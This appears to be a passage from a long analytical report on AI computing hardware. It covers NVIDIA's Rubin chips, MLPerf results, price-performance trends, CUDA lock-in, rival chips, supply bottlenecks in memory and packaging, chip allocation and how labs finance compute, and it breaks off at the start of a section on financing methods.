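Transistors are tiny switches, and a chip with more of them can do more multiplications at once. Manufacturers pack them more tightly in each generation, but much of the increase in transistors per chip comes from using more silicon. The H100 is a single piece of silicon (a die), while Blackwell and Rubin each join two. The number of transistors per die rose from 80 billion in the H100 to 104 billion in Blackwell and 168 billion in Rubin. TSMC makes Rubin on its 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

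Neural networks tolerate rounding, so a chip can store and multiply their numbers using fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and take less time to move. But the rounding errors can spoil a long training run, so developers give small groups of numbers a shared scaling factor and keep sensitive steps at higher precision. From the GB200 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 1.6x, in line with the transistor count, while 8-bit speed rose 3.5x. Most of the 8-bit gain therefore comes from a design that favours short numbers, and a lab benefits from that design only if its model can work with them.

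Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. It often limits inference, because the chip must read the model's parameters again for every new token. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and stores each in 8 bits. Each token requires reading 100 GB, which takes 12.5 milliseconds on a GB300 at 8 TB/s and about 5 milliseconds on a Rubin at 19.2 TB/s. A single GB300 could therefore generate at most 80 tokens a second for one user, and a Rubin about 190. Operators serve many users at once so that the users share each read of the parameters.

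Large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips running them must constantly exchange results. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, data may move between chips at every layer. Hopper's fastest links joined eight GPUs in a server. Blackwell extended them to a rack of 72 GPUs, which can work much like one very large chip. Outside the rack, data travels over a slower network.

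Launch figures can overstate a chip's performance. NVIDIA's best-known number for Rubin, 50 PFLOPS at 4 bits, assumes that the chip can skip some of the multiplications. Without that assumption, the figure is 35 PFLOPS. When NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported memory bandwidth of 22 TB/s, but the October specification is 13% lower. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison from January, put the bandwidth gain over the GB300 at 2.74x, but the gain is now 2.4x.

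### How fast are the chips in tests?

The best public check is MLPerf, a group of tests that the industry consortium MLCommons runs. The training tests measure how fast a system trains a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Companies follow common rules but submit their own results, so they can choose their entries and tune them heavily.

In the round of 16 November 2026, 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. This 1.9x gain was the largest across the seven tests. On the other six, which included reinforcement learning and image generation, Rubin was 1.4x to 1.6x as fast per GPU, according to NVIDIA (2026). Based on peak speeds alone, Rubin would be 2.3x as fast at 4 bits and 3.5x as fast at 8 bits.

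CoreWeave compared Rubin with the older GB200 and found a gain of 2.7x on DeepSeek-V3 with 256 GPUs and 1.9x on a small Llama model with 72 GPUs. NVIDIA advertises that Rubin can train mixture-of-experts models with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200, but this is a projection for a model with 10 trillion parameters. All the MLPerf runs are very short. NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 entry used about 71 chip-hours, while DeepSeek's final training run took 2.8 million, so we can learn little from the tests about how often new racks fail over months of work.

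The training gain looks smaller per watt. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists Rubin's power consumption as 2,300 watts and the GB300's as 1,400. If both chips draw that much during training, Rubin's training speed per watt is between 15% lower and 18% higher than the GB300's. A lab with no spare power would gain little from switching, at least until NVIDIA improves Rubin's software.

Inference has improved more. In MLPerf's September 2026 round, Rubin was 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300 by NVIDIA's account, or about 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast per watt. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, claims a gain of more than 10x per watt for AI agents. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* notes that this result is preliminary and compares the two systems at the same response speed.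 Such comparisons can produce very large ratios because an older system that must answer quickly can serve only a few users at a time, so an operator whose users can wait would see a smaller gain.

### More chips or better chips?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems built between 2019 and early 2025. The leading systems' performance at 16-bit precision grew 2.5x a year. The number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew 1.6x a year, so more chips and better chips contributed equally.

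The largest systems also became more powerful through both more chips and faster chips. In January 2019, the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 NVIDIA V100s. By March 2025, it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Colossus had about seven times as many chips, and each was at least seven times as fast.

But part of this improvement comes from more expensive chips. A GPU with two dies, for example, counts as one chip although it uses twice the silicon. Pilz and colleagues also found that the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9x a year after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.3x a year. On a logarithmic scale, better performance per dollar accounts for 30% of the growth in performance, and higher spending accounts for the other 70%. The researchers also attribute the growth mainly to a surge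 in investment. Their data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity, and their cost estimate for any one system could be off by a factor of three.

Epoch AI estimates price-performance from chip sales, which cover far more of the market. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were still mostly getting H100s, then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell chips. At 2025 prices, a GB200 offered 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and a GB300 offered 2.33 times.

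Epoch multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits it works with, so doubling the speed by halving the precision doesn't count as an improvement, even if the trained model is just as good. This makes the estimate conservative for labs that have learned to train at lower precision. However, using peak speeds can overstate progress, because real gains are often smaller.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5x a year. Price-performance improves 1.49x a year, and multiplying the two gives 5.2x, close to the 5x annual growth in training compute. Better price-performance therefore explains about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and higher spending explains nearly all the rest. If compute drives half of AI progress, price-performance directly contributes about an eighth of that progress.

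Better chips may also have a larger indirect effect, which the division into quarters and eighths can't capture. Labs might not have raised their budgets so quickly if each dollar had bought less computing power. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which better infrastructure produces more capable AI, which attracts users and then more investment.

### What a yearly release cycle does

NVIDIA used to introduce a new generation of data-centre GPUs about every two years, but now aims to release a new or improved one every year. The Rubin generation brought in nearly $20 billion, almost a fifth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue, in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA said its hyperscale customers got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the first Blackwell racks.

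A lab that knows a faster chip is coming could delay a training run until it arrives. If a run takes T months on current chips and the new ones are s times as fast, waiting saves time only if they arrive within T × (1 − 1/s) months. For a nine-month run, about the longest that Epoch considers worthwhile, and chips 1.4 to 2 times as fast, that limit is about 2.5 to 4.5 months. If new chips come out yearly, the lab should therefore start on the chips it has for most of the year.

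Data centres are harder to plan than training runs. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a company that starts one today must plan its power and cooling for chips that may be two generations away. If those chips are late, an expensive site could sit partly empty. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reported rumours that Kyber NVL144, a rack planned for 2027, had slipped to 2028. NVIDIA said its roadmap was intact. Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the rumours. In November, Kress said the roadmap was on track.

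Buyers switch to new chips quickly. Epoch estimates that quarterly spending on H100s and H200s peaked at $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to $0.6 billion by the end of 2025, when Blackwell took almost 80% of spending. The mix of chips already in data centres changes more slowly. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the H100 provided more than half of total performance only by July 2024, about two years after it first went on sale.

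Rents for older chips have risen despite yearly releases of new ones. In Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Kress says customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Rents for the GB300's generation had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Kress has an interest in reassuring buyers that their chips will last, but the claim makes sense while demand exceeds supply. A renter will keep paying for an old chip if it earns more than it costs, even if a better one exists.

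New chip generations have therefore mostly added to the stock of compute instead of replacing older chips. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so operators would probably retire them first if the shortage ended or they needed the power for Rubin chips.

### Why software made it costly to leave NVIDIA

In 2007, NVIDIA released CUDA, a set of programming tools that lets developers use GPUs for general calculations, not just graphics. Researchers adopted it early for neural networks, and NVIDIA added libraries of fast routines for common operations and for communication between chips. Most researchers write their models in frameworks such as PyTorch, which were built to run well on these libraries.

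A researcher can often move a PyTorch model to another company's chip with few visible changes to its code, but making it run fast is difficult. Engineers write kernels, small programs that control how the chip moves and multiplies data, and a kernel that suits one chip can be slow or unusable on another. A lab that switches may also need to replace its debugging tools, check that differences in rounding do not disrupt training, and learn how the new machines fail.

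*MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that software tuning alone made NVIDIA's existing chips 20% to 85% faster and AMD's about 20% faster. For inference, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* claims that software raised the GB300's output by up to 2.7x in a single round, a bigger gain than many new chips bring. A rival with equally good hardware could therefore still be half as fast if its software were less well tuned.

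These costs matter less to a frontier lab than to a small company. Moving to a new chip is largely a fixed cost, while the savings grow with the computing bill. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on compute would save $2 billion if another chip did the same work for 20% less, enough to pay 2,000 engineers $1 million each. A start-up that spends $1 million would save $200,000, which might not cover one engineer's pay.

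Newer tools have also made it easier to switch between chips. OpenAI's Triton language lets developers write kernels for both NVIDIA and AMD chips without using CUDA directly. Google's JAX framework uses a compiler that can produce code for both TPUs and GPUs. But CUDA remains a strong reason for cloud customers to ask for NVIDIA chips. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both run NVIDIA's Rubin racks, although each company has designed its own AI chip.

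### How good are the alternatives?

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, which is the clearest evidence that a lab can reach the frontier without NVIDIA. Google's largest entry in the November 2026 MLPerf round used 8,192 TPU7x chips, according to Schilling, while NVIDIA's largest used 10,240 GB300s. Google has also begun selling TPU systems to outside customers, and Observer reports that these sales contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter.

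Anthropic, one of the leading AI labs, uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Amazon said in October 2025 that Anthropic was using a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips to build and run Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy up to one gigawatt of NVIDIA-based capacity. NVIDIA called this the first time Anthropic had adopted its architecture, according to a summary by the investment platform Longport. That claim is exaggerated, because Anthropic had already said it used some NVIDIA GPUs, but Claude had plainly not depended on them.

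Google and Amazon save money by using their own chips chiefly because they avoid NVIDIA's profit margin, and probably not because their designs are better. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 gives 1.9 times. But Epoch prices the Google and Amazon chips at what the companies pay to have them made, and the GB300 at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's profit. NVIDIA's gross margin is about 75%, so its chips cost roughly a quarter of their selling price to make. At that cost, a GB300 would offer more performance per dollar than either of the other chips.

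AMD competes most directly, since it sells GPUs to anyone. Its MI355X has 185 billion transistors and 288 GB of memory, according to AMD. Digital Applied's *MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) puts it within 5–6% of NVIDIA's B200, an early Blackwell chip, on language-model training in June 2026, though this is an agency's blog post and a weak source. By then NVIDIA was selling the faster GB300. AMD is further behind in scale. Its largest training entry in November used 128 chips, one-eightieth as many as NVIDIA's largest. It did better in inference, where one system in the September round combined 512 chips.

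The MI450 and its rack, Helios, are meant to close that gap. Helios links 72 GPUs, as NVIDIA's racks do. AMD announced in 2025 that each GPU would have 432 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s, which is 50% more memory than Rubin has, at about the same bandwidth. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with one gigawatt of MI450s in the second half of 2026. The deal also gave OpenAI rights to buy AMD shares. The specifications suggest that AMD can design a comparable chip, but they don't show that thousands of them can train a frontier model reliably.

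OpenAI is also designing its own chip with Broadcom. The companies announced in October 2025 that they would deploy ten gigawatts of these chips between late 2026 and the end of 2029. As with the MI450, the contract shows that OpenAI wants an alternative but doesn't show how well the chip performs.

NVIDIA is probably easiest to replace in inference. An operator can tune a finished model for one type of chip and then run it millions of times. A failed chip also interrupts only some users, while in training it can stop the whole run. Lior Prosor, an investor who spoke to Observer, expects NVIDIA to lose some of this market. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA CFO Colette Kress avoided a direct answer when an analyst asked whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips.

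### Would similar chips have arrived without NVIDIA?

The argument that NVIDIA created the current pace rests on timing. NVIDIA had mature software and GPUs ready when demand for AI training took off, it now releases chips every year, and it sold complete racks of 72 GPUs well before AMD did. Kress told investors in August that only compute limits the frontier labs' growth (Fortune, 2026). She is an executive of the company that sells that compute, but most spending on AI chips between 2023 and 2025 did go to NVIDIA.

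A counterargument is that much of the improvement comes from technology NVIDIA's rivals can also buy. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the long-run gain to higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. TSMC and the memory makers supply AMD, Google and Amazon as well as NVIDIA. Google began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015, before the current boom.

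Price-performance is also not clearly improving faster than before. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the performance per dollar of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every 2.1 years. The recent estimate is 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3, so the older rate is still plausible. The two studies measure performance differently, which makes a small acceleration hard to detect. But if NVIDIA's yearly cycle had greatly sped up these gains, the difference should be larger.

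By a rough calculation, if every new chip arrived a year late and budgets stayed the same, labs would get about a third less performance for their money at any given time. Training compute grows 5x a year, so labs would need about three months to make up the difference. Losing a major generation would set them back further. By the same rough method, labs still buying H100s instead of GB300s at the end of 2025 would have been about six months behind. In both cases, the delay to AI capabilities would be shorter if software kept improving at its usual rate.

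These estimates assume that labs could buy more chips to compensate, or that AMD and Google could replace any chips NVIDIA failed to deliver. In a shortage, neither could happen quickly, because NVIDIA's rivals need the same factories and memory. Over several years, similar chips would probably have appeared without NVIDIA. In any given year, its influence depends more on how much factory and memory capacity it has already reserved than on how good its designs are.

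## What limits the number of AI chips, and who gets them?

In late 2026, the main limit on AI chip production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC's most advanced wafers are also scarce. NVIDIA has reserved so much of both that its rivals' output depends partly on what it leaves them. NVIDIA also chooses which customers get its chips first, and outsiders know little about how it decides.

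Customers' forecasts implied that NVIDIA's sales would double in its 2028 fiscal year (about February 2027 to January 2028). But in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), NVIDIA forecast growth of only about 70% because it could not get enough supply. On those numbers, it could meet about 85% of demand. In November it raised its growth forecast to 75%. The true gap may be smaller, since buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need. NVIDIA is also raising prices, so the number of chips will probably grow more slowly than revenue.

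### From silicon wafer to working data centre

A shortage of processors, memory or packaging limits the output of AI chips, even when the other two are plentiful. Existing factories take months to make a chip, but new factories take years to build.

TSMC makes processors on silicon discs called wafers, which usually spend three to four months on its most advanced production lines. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says all the main AI chip families are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, in 2026, where they compete with phone and PC processors. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that AI chips take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to need at least two more years to build enough capacity.

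High memory prices have weakened phone sales, which frees wafers for AI. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers now used for phones would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. To expand, TSMC also needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In an interview cited in a SemiWiki forum post (2026), SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, suggests that these machines are becoming the next bottleneck.

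Advanced packaging places the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. The research firm TrendForce expected CoWoS capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and the shortfall to shrink from about 20% to about 10% over the year, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. Packaging takes weeks, but adding new lines takes much longer. SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company, agreed in November 2026 to add lines for NVIDIA that should be ready by mid-2029, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC*. Kinsus, a substrate maker, plans to start production on its new lines in the second half of 2027 and reach the target capacity a year later.

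Memory makers produce HBM by stacking chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and connecting them vertically. Turning a blank wafer into a tested stack typically takes about half a year, and building a new memory factory takes two years or more. According to The Decoder, each gigabyte of HBM uses wafer capacity that could have produced about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio could approach four. NVIDIA also relies heavily on one supplier, SK Hynix. Analysts cited in The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race* estimate that SK Hynix accounts for 60% to 70% of the HBM4, the newest type of HBM, allocated to NVIDIA's Vera Rubin.

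Racks are the quickest step. Foxconn and other manufacturers assemble them, and the largest cloud companies now get new ones running in about a month.

A data center's building and power supply can take longer to secure than its chips. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told analysts that companies often need to secure land, power and the building's shell two or three years ahead. In August 2026, NVIDIA agreed to back a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio that will run its chips for OpenAI. According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026), the site will have nine buildings, and the first should be ready in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028.

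Connecting to the grid is often the slowest part of building a data center, because the utility may need to build new lines and substations. In crowded regions such as northern Virginia, this can take several years. Some developers generate power on site instead, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis in 2024.

### How the bottleneck has moved

In 2023, packaging capacity limited the supply of AI chips. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was in CoWoS, the company's advanced packaging technology, not in the chips themselves. He said TSMC could meet only about 80% of customers' needs and expected the shortage to last about 18 months. His forecast was roughly right, since component data in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* show packaging as the major bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025.

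During 2025, electricity became a second limit. Longport's summary of NVIDIA's November 2025 earnings call describes a shortage of power as well as chips. At about the same time, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. More chip-packaging capacity would not have helped Microsoft then, although it would have helped a company with an empty data centre.

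By late 2026, memory was the tightest constraint on the supply of AI chips. On the August call, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that prices would rise further into 2027. CIO Dive reported that NVIDIA expects the memory bottleneck to last through the end of fiscal 2028. But prices may make memory look scarcer than wafers, because memory makers raise prices quickly in a shortage, while TSMC changes its prices more slowly. A wafer shortage would therefore lead mainly to longer waits.

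Power will probably be the next limit for many companies. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* calls securing land, power and buildings the "next critical phase" of construction. NVIDIA expected neoclouds to grow from about 3 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts a year later, so some companies are still finding sites quickly. Kress, NVIDIA's CFO, also said that the company's chips were fully used in every cloud it serves, though that would not count chips stored until a building is ready.

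### How NVIDIA reserves supply

NVIDIA secures components by promising to buy them long before it needs them. These commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). They reached $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. NVIDIA attributed the last two increases mainly to memory. The table shows when the commitments are due, based on NVIDIA's July figures and Tom's Hardware's report of the October figures.

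| Fiscal year | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Most of the new commitments are for fiscal 2028. NVIDIA's forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion that year, and at its expected gross margin of 72% to 73%, the products would cost about $200 billion to make. NVIDIA has therefore already committed to buying roughly as much as its forecast sales require. Higher memory prices account for some of the increase in commitments, so the amount of memory has grown by less than its dollar value.

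NVIDIA also pays for new production lines. Its agreements with the packaging company Amkor are worth nearly $3 billion and include advance payments for factories in Arizona and South Korea. It is also putting billions of dollars into SPIL's expansion. NVIDIA and Samsung Electro-Mechanics are investing together in substrate lines that will be dedicated to NVIDIA's products, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026). The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds Samsung Electro-Mechanics to substrate supply chain, plans capacity expansion* (2026) reports that NVIDIA expects its agreements with three substrate makers to contribute to a 2.5-fold increase in capacity over three years.

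Few rivals could take on the same risk. If demand fell, NVIDIA would still owe its suppliers for components it might not be able to use. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang was worried about this in August because large cloud companies were trying to rely less on NVIDIA's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*.

NVIDIA may also pay less for memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge it $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027, about 19% less than the $3.70 to $4.10 that AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google would pay. Neither SK Hynix nor NVIDIA has confirmed these prices. SemiAnalysis also believes that the two companies have an informal arrangement that gives SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, preferential access to NVIDIA's GPUs.

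Even if the estimate is right, the discount is fairly small compared with the price of an AI system. AMD's MI450 has 432 GB of memory, or 3,456 gigabits, so AMD would pay about $2,400 to $2,800 more per GPU than it would at NVIDIA's price. NVIDIA's projections for the Ohio site imply revenue of $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including networking and other equipment. A rival could absorb an extra $2,800 by accepting a slightly lower margin, but it would have a much bigger problem if it could not get the memory at all.

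### Does reserving supply shut rivals out?

Tom's Hardware argues that NVIDIA's orders with TSMC and other manufacturers deny competitors the capacity they need. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, from Creative Strategies, estimates that NVIDIA has secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, roughly half of all production. Creative Strategies' industry contacts also said that NVIDIA was taking most of the capacity TSMC kept adding to its plans. If so, AMD and the companies that design their own chips gain little from TSMC's expansion.

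The counterargument is that much of this capacity would not exist without NVIDIA's orders. A memory or packaging factory costs billions of dollars and can lose money for years if demand falls. A guaranteed buyer reduces that risk, and long-term commitments make it easier for SK Hynix to expand, according to The Next Web. Tom's Hardware, despite its criticism, warns that suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea may invest less without the assurances Huang used to give them.

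Both arguments are plausible, but for different years. The new SPIL and Kinsus lines will not be fully ready until after fiscal 2028 ends, so most of the $203 billion NVIDIA has committed for that year must go to factories that already exist or are well under construction. NVIDIA's rivals cannot have what it takes from those factories. Orders for later years are more likely to add capacity, although suppliers will dedicate some of the new lines to NVIDIA. Suppliers may also have started some of today's factories because they expected orders like these, which would strengthen NVIDIA's case.

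SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA's rivals to have access to more capacity later, and believes customers other than NVIDIA could account for more than 70% of TSMC's capacity in 2028. But TSMC also makes processors for phones, PCs and cars, so we can't tell from this figure how much capacity AMD or Google will get for AI.

Shutting rivals out would probably affect who owns AI compute more than how much of it there is. For example, the phone wafers that could become 700,000 Rubins could instead become 1.5 million TPUs. By the companies' published peak speeds, the TPUs would together be about a quarter faster at 16-bit precision, while the Rubins would be nearly 80% faster at 8-bit. The TPUs would also need over 40% more HBM. Neither option is clearly better for AI development as a whole, but the choice matters a lot to Google and Anthropic, which rely heavily on chips from NVIDIA's competitors.

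### Who gets the finished chips?

TSMC and the memory makers divide their output among chip designers, and then NVIDIA and the cloud companies decide who gets the finished machines. Google can give its TPUs directly to its own researchers, while OpenAI gets most of its compute from cloud companies.

Hyperscalers still buy most of NVIDIA's data-centre products, but their share is shrinking. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that other customers accounted for 44% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, up from about 31% a year earlier. Hyperscalers also rent capacity from neoclouds, so their 56% share of revenue may understate their share of chip use.

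NVIDIA has good reason to support neoclouds because Amazon, Google and Microsoft design their own AI chips and could eventually buy fewer GPUs, while most neoclouds have no plans to design chips. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* summarises Patel's view that Huang was funding neoclouds to create a "multipolar world", in which no small group of buyers dominates. NVIDIA intends to use its financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings, and CoreWeave has agreed to adopt new NVIDIA systems early, according to 01net's *NVIDIA and CoreWeave Strengthen Collaboration to Accelerate Buildout of AI Factories*.

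Large customers can also reserve chips years in advance. Amazon's cloud business plans to install another 2 million NVIDIA GPUs by mid-2028. NVIDIA says OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. A small lab can't make commitments on that scale, so it must rent whatever a cloud company has available.

NVIDIA doesn't sell each chip to the highest bidder, though in principle it could. According to Tom's Hardware, it honoured existing orders at the agreed prices even as its own costs rose. When customers want more chips than are available at the current price, NVIDIA has to choose between them by something other than price, which gives it discretion it would not have if supply were plentiful.

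Most of what is known about that discretion comes from executives. In February 2024, Huang told analysts that NVIDIA tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. Later that year, Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said he and Elon Musk had begged Huang for more GPUs over dinner. In August 2026, Kress called NVIDIA a "neutral partner" to neoclouds and governments because it does not own a cloud.

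NVIDIA's financial support for some customers makes it hard to regard its allocation of chips as neutral. Under a rule that favours customers with a finished data centre, this support can affect who gets chips, because it helps determine who has a data centre. NVIDIA's credit guarantees for the Ohio site, for example, reserve power and buildings for OpenAI, subject to limited exceptions. If SemiAnalysis is right about SK Group, some customers also get priority in return for components. There is no public record of who asked for chips and had to wait, so outsiders cannot measure how often such arrangements change the order in which customers receive them.

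Even a short wait for chips can matter. Training compute usually grows 5x a year, so a lab three months behind its rival has about a third less of it. However, long-term contracts limit NVIDIA's choices about who gets chips, as does the risk that a disappointed customer will buy TPUs or AMD chips instead.

### When do high margins slow AI development?

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. At NVIDIA's margin of about 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. If NVIDIA accepted a margin of 50%, it would charge $50, and a buyer with $1,000 could afford 20 chips instead of 10.

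But if there is only enough memory or packaging capacity for 10 chips, the buyer still gets 10 and keeps the other $500. The buyer could spend that money on researchers, data or electricity, but the lower price would not increase the total number of AI chips. While the shortage lasts, lower prices would mostly move money from NVIDIA to whichever customers it chose to supply.

Memory makers are already taking some of that money. NVIDIA expects its margin to fall from 74.8% in the quarter ending in October 2026 to between 71% and 72% in the next one. If its selling prices stayed the same, $100 worth of products would cost about $28.50 to make, up from about $25. NVIDIA's planned price rises should recover part of the added cost, and customers have already received notice of increases above 15% for some AI servers, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*.

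High chip margins slow AI development when money is scarcer than components. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $60 billion, of which up to $40 billion goes to NVIDIA. At a 75% margin, that $40 billion of equipment costs NVIDIA $10 billion to make. At a 50% margin, NVIDIA would charge $20 billion for it, and the data centre would cost $40 billion. Buyers could then build 50% more with the same budget, provided they could find the power and sites. NVIDIA forecasts that supply will remain short until at least January 2028, so lower margins would have their full effect only after that.

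University researchers and small labs are short of money even now. They can't outbid a hyperscaler for rented GPUs, and high prices force them to run fewer experiments. High margins could therefore slow progress without changing the total number of chips, if those researchers would have discovered something the large labs missed. A cut in chip prices would help them only if cloud companies passed it on, which those companies have little reason to do while customers are competing for every available machine.

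Margins also affect how quickly the shortage ends. NVIDIA's profits allow it to pay suppliers in advance, and the prospect of similar profits encourages other companies to design competing chips. But NVIDIA also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, according to its results, more than nine times the value of its agreements with Amkor. Spending more of that money on factories might bring more chips in 2029 but would add few in 2027, because even fully funded lines take about two years to build.

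## How do chipmakers and investors pay for AI growth ahead of revenue?

Frontier labs order computing power years before they have the revenue to pay for it. Hyperscalers cover much of the shortfall with profits from their other businesses, and lenders and chipmakers cover a growing share of the rest. Support from NVIDIA and AMD probably lets OpenAI build more than it could alone. But most of the extra compute will arrive in 2028 or later, and paying for it requires revenue to keep growing very fast.

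### What the labs earn and what they plan to spend

OpenAI is private and does not publish audited accounts. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it exceeds actual revenue over the past year. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its September figure. Less than seven weeks earlier, press reports had put the figure at just over $40 billion. Growth of about 70% in that time is hard to believe, so the reports may define revenue differently.

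Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single unnamed source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The company was due to join the stock market on 19 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. Better numbers should follow, because listed companies must publish audited accounts.

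If both reports are right, the two labs have combined revenue of about $135 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The planned 2026 spending is more than five times the two labs' revenue, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because the four companies also earn money from other cloud customers and their own AI products, and some of the spending is unrelated to AI.

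OpenAI's plans are also large compared with its revenue. Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026) reports that NVIDIA could earn $600 billion by 2030 from selling OpenAI 16 gigawatts of computing power. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that would be $150 billion a year, more than twice the $70 billion that Axios reported. The $600 billion excludes the AMD and Broadcom chips OpenAI has agreed to deploy. But OpenAI rents much of its compute, so it can spread the cost over several years while someone else pays for the chips upfront.

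Plans like these are very sensitive to revenue growth. Suppose a lab expects its revenue to triple every year and orders a data centre that takes two years to build. It will size the data centre for nine times its current revenue. If revenue only doubles each year, it will have quadrupled by the time the site opens, but the data centre will still be more than twice as large as the lab can afford, and the lab could run into trouble.

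### Four ways to pay early

The simplest form of support is an equity investment, in which a supplier buys shares in its customer and the customer spends the cash on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab that buys $40 billion of its chips. If the chips cost $10 billion to make, the chipmaker gains $20 billion in cash and a stake in the lab. It still profits if the stake becomes worthless, as long as the lab has paid for the chips.

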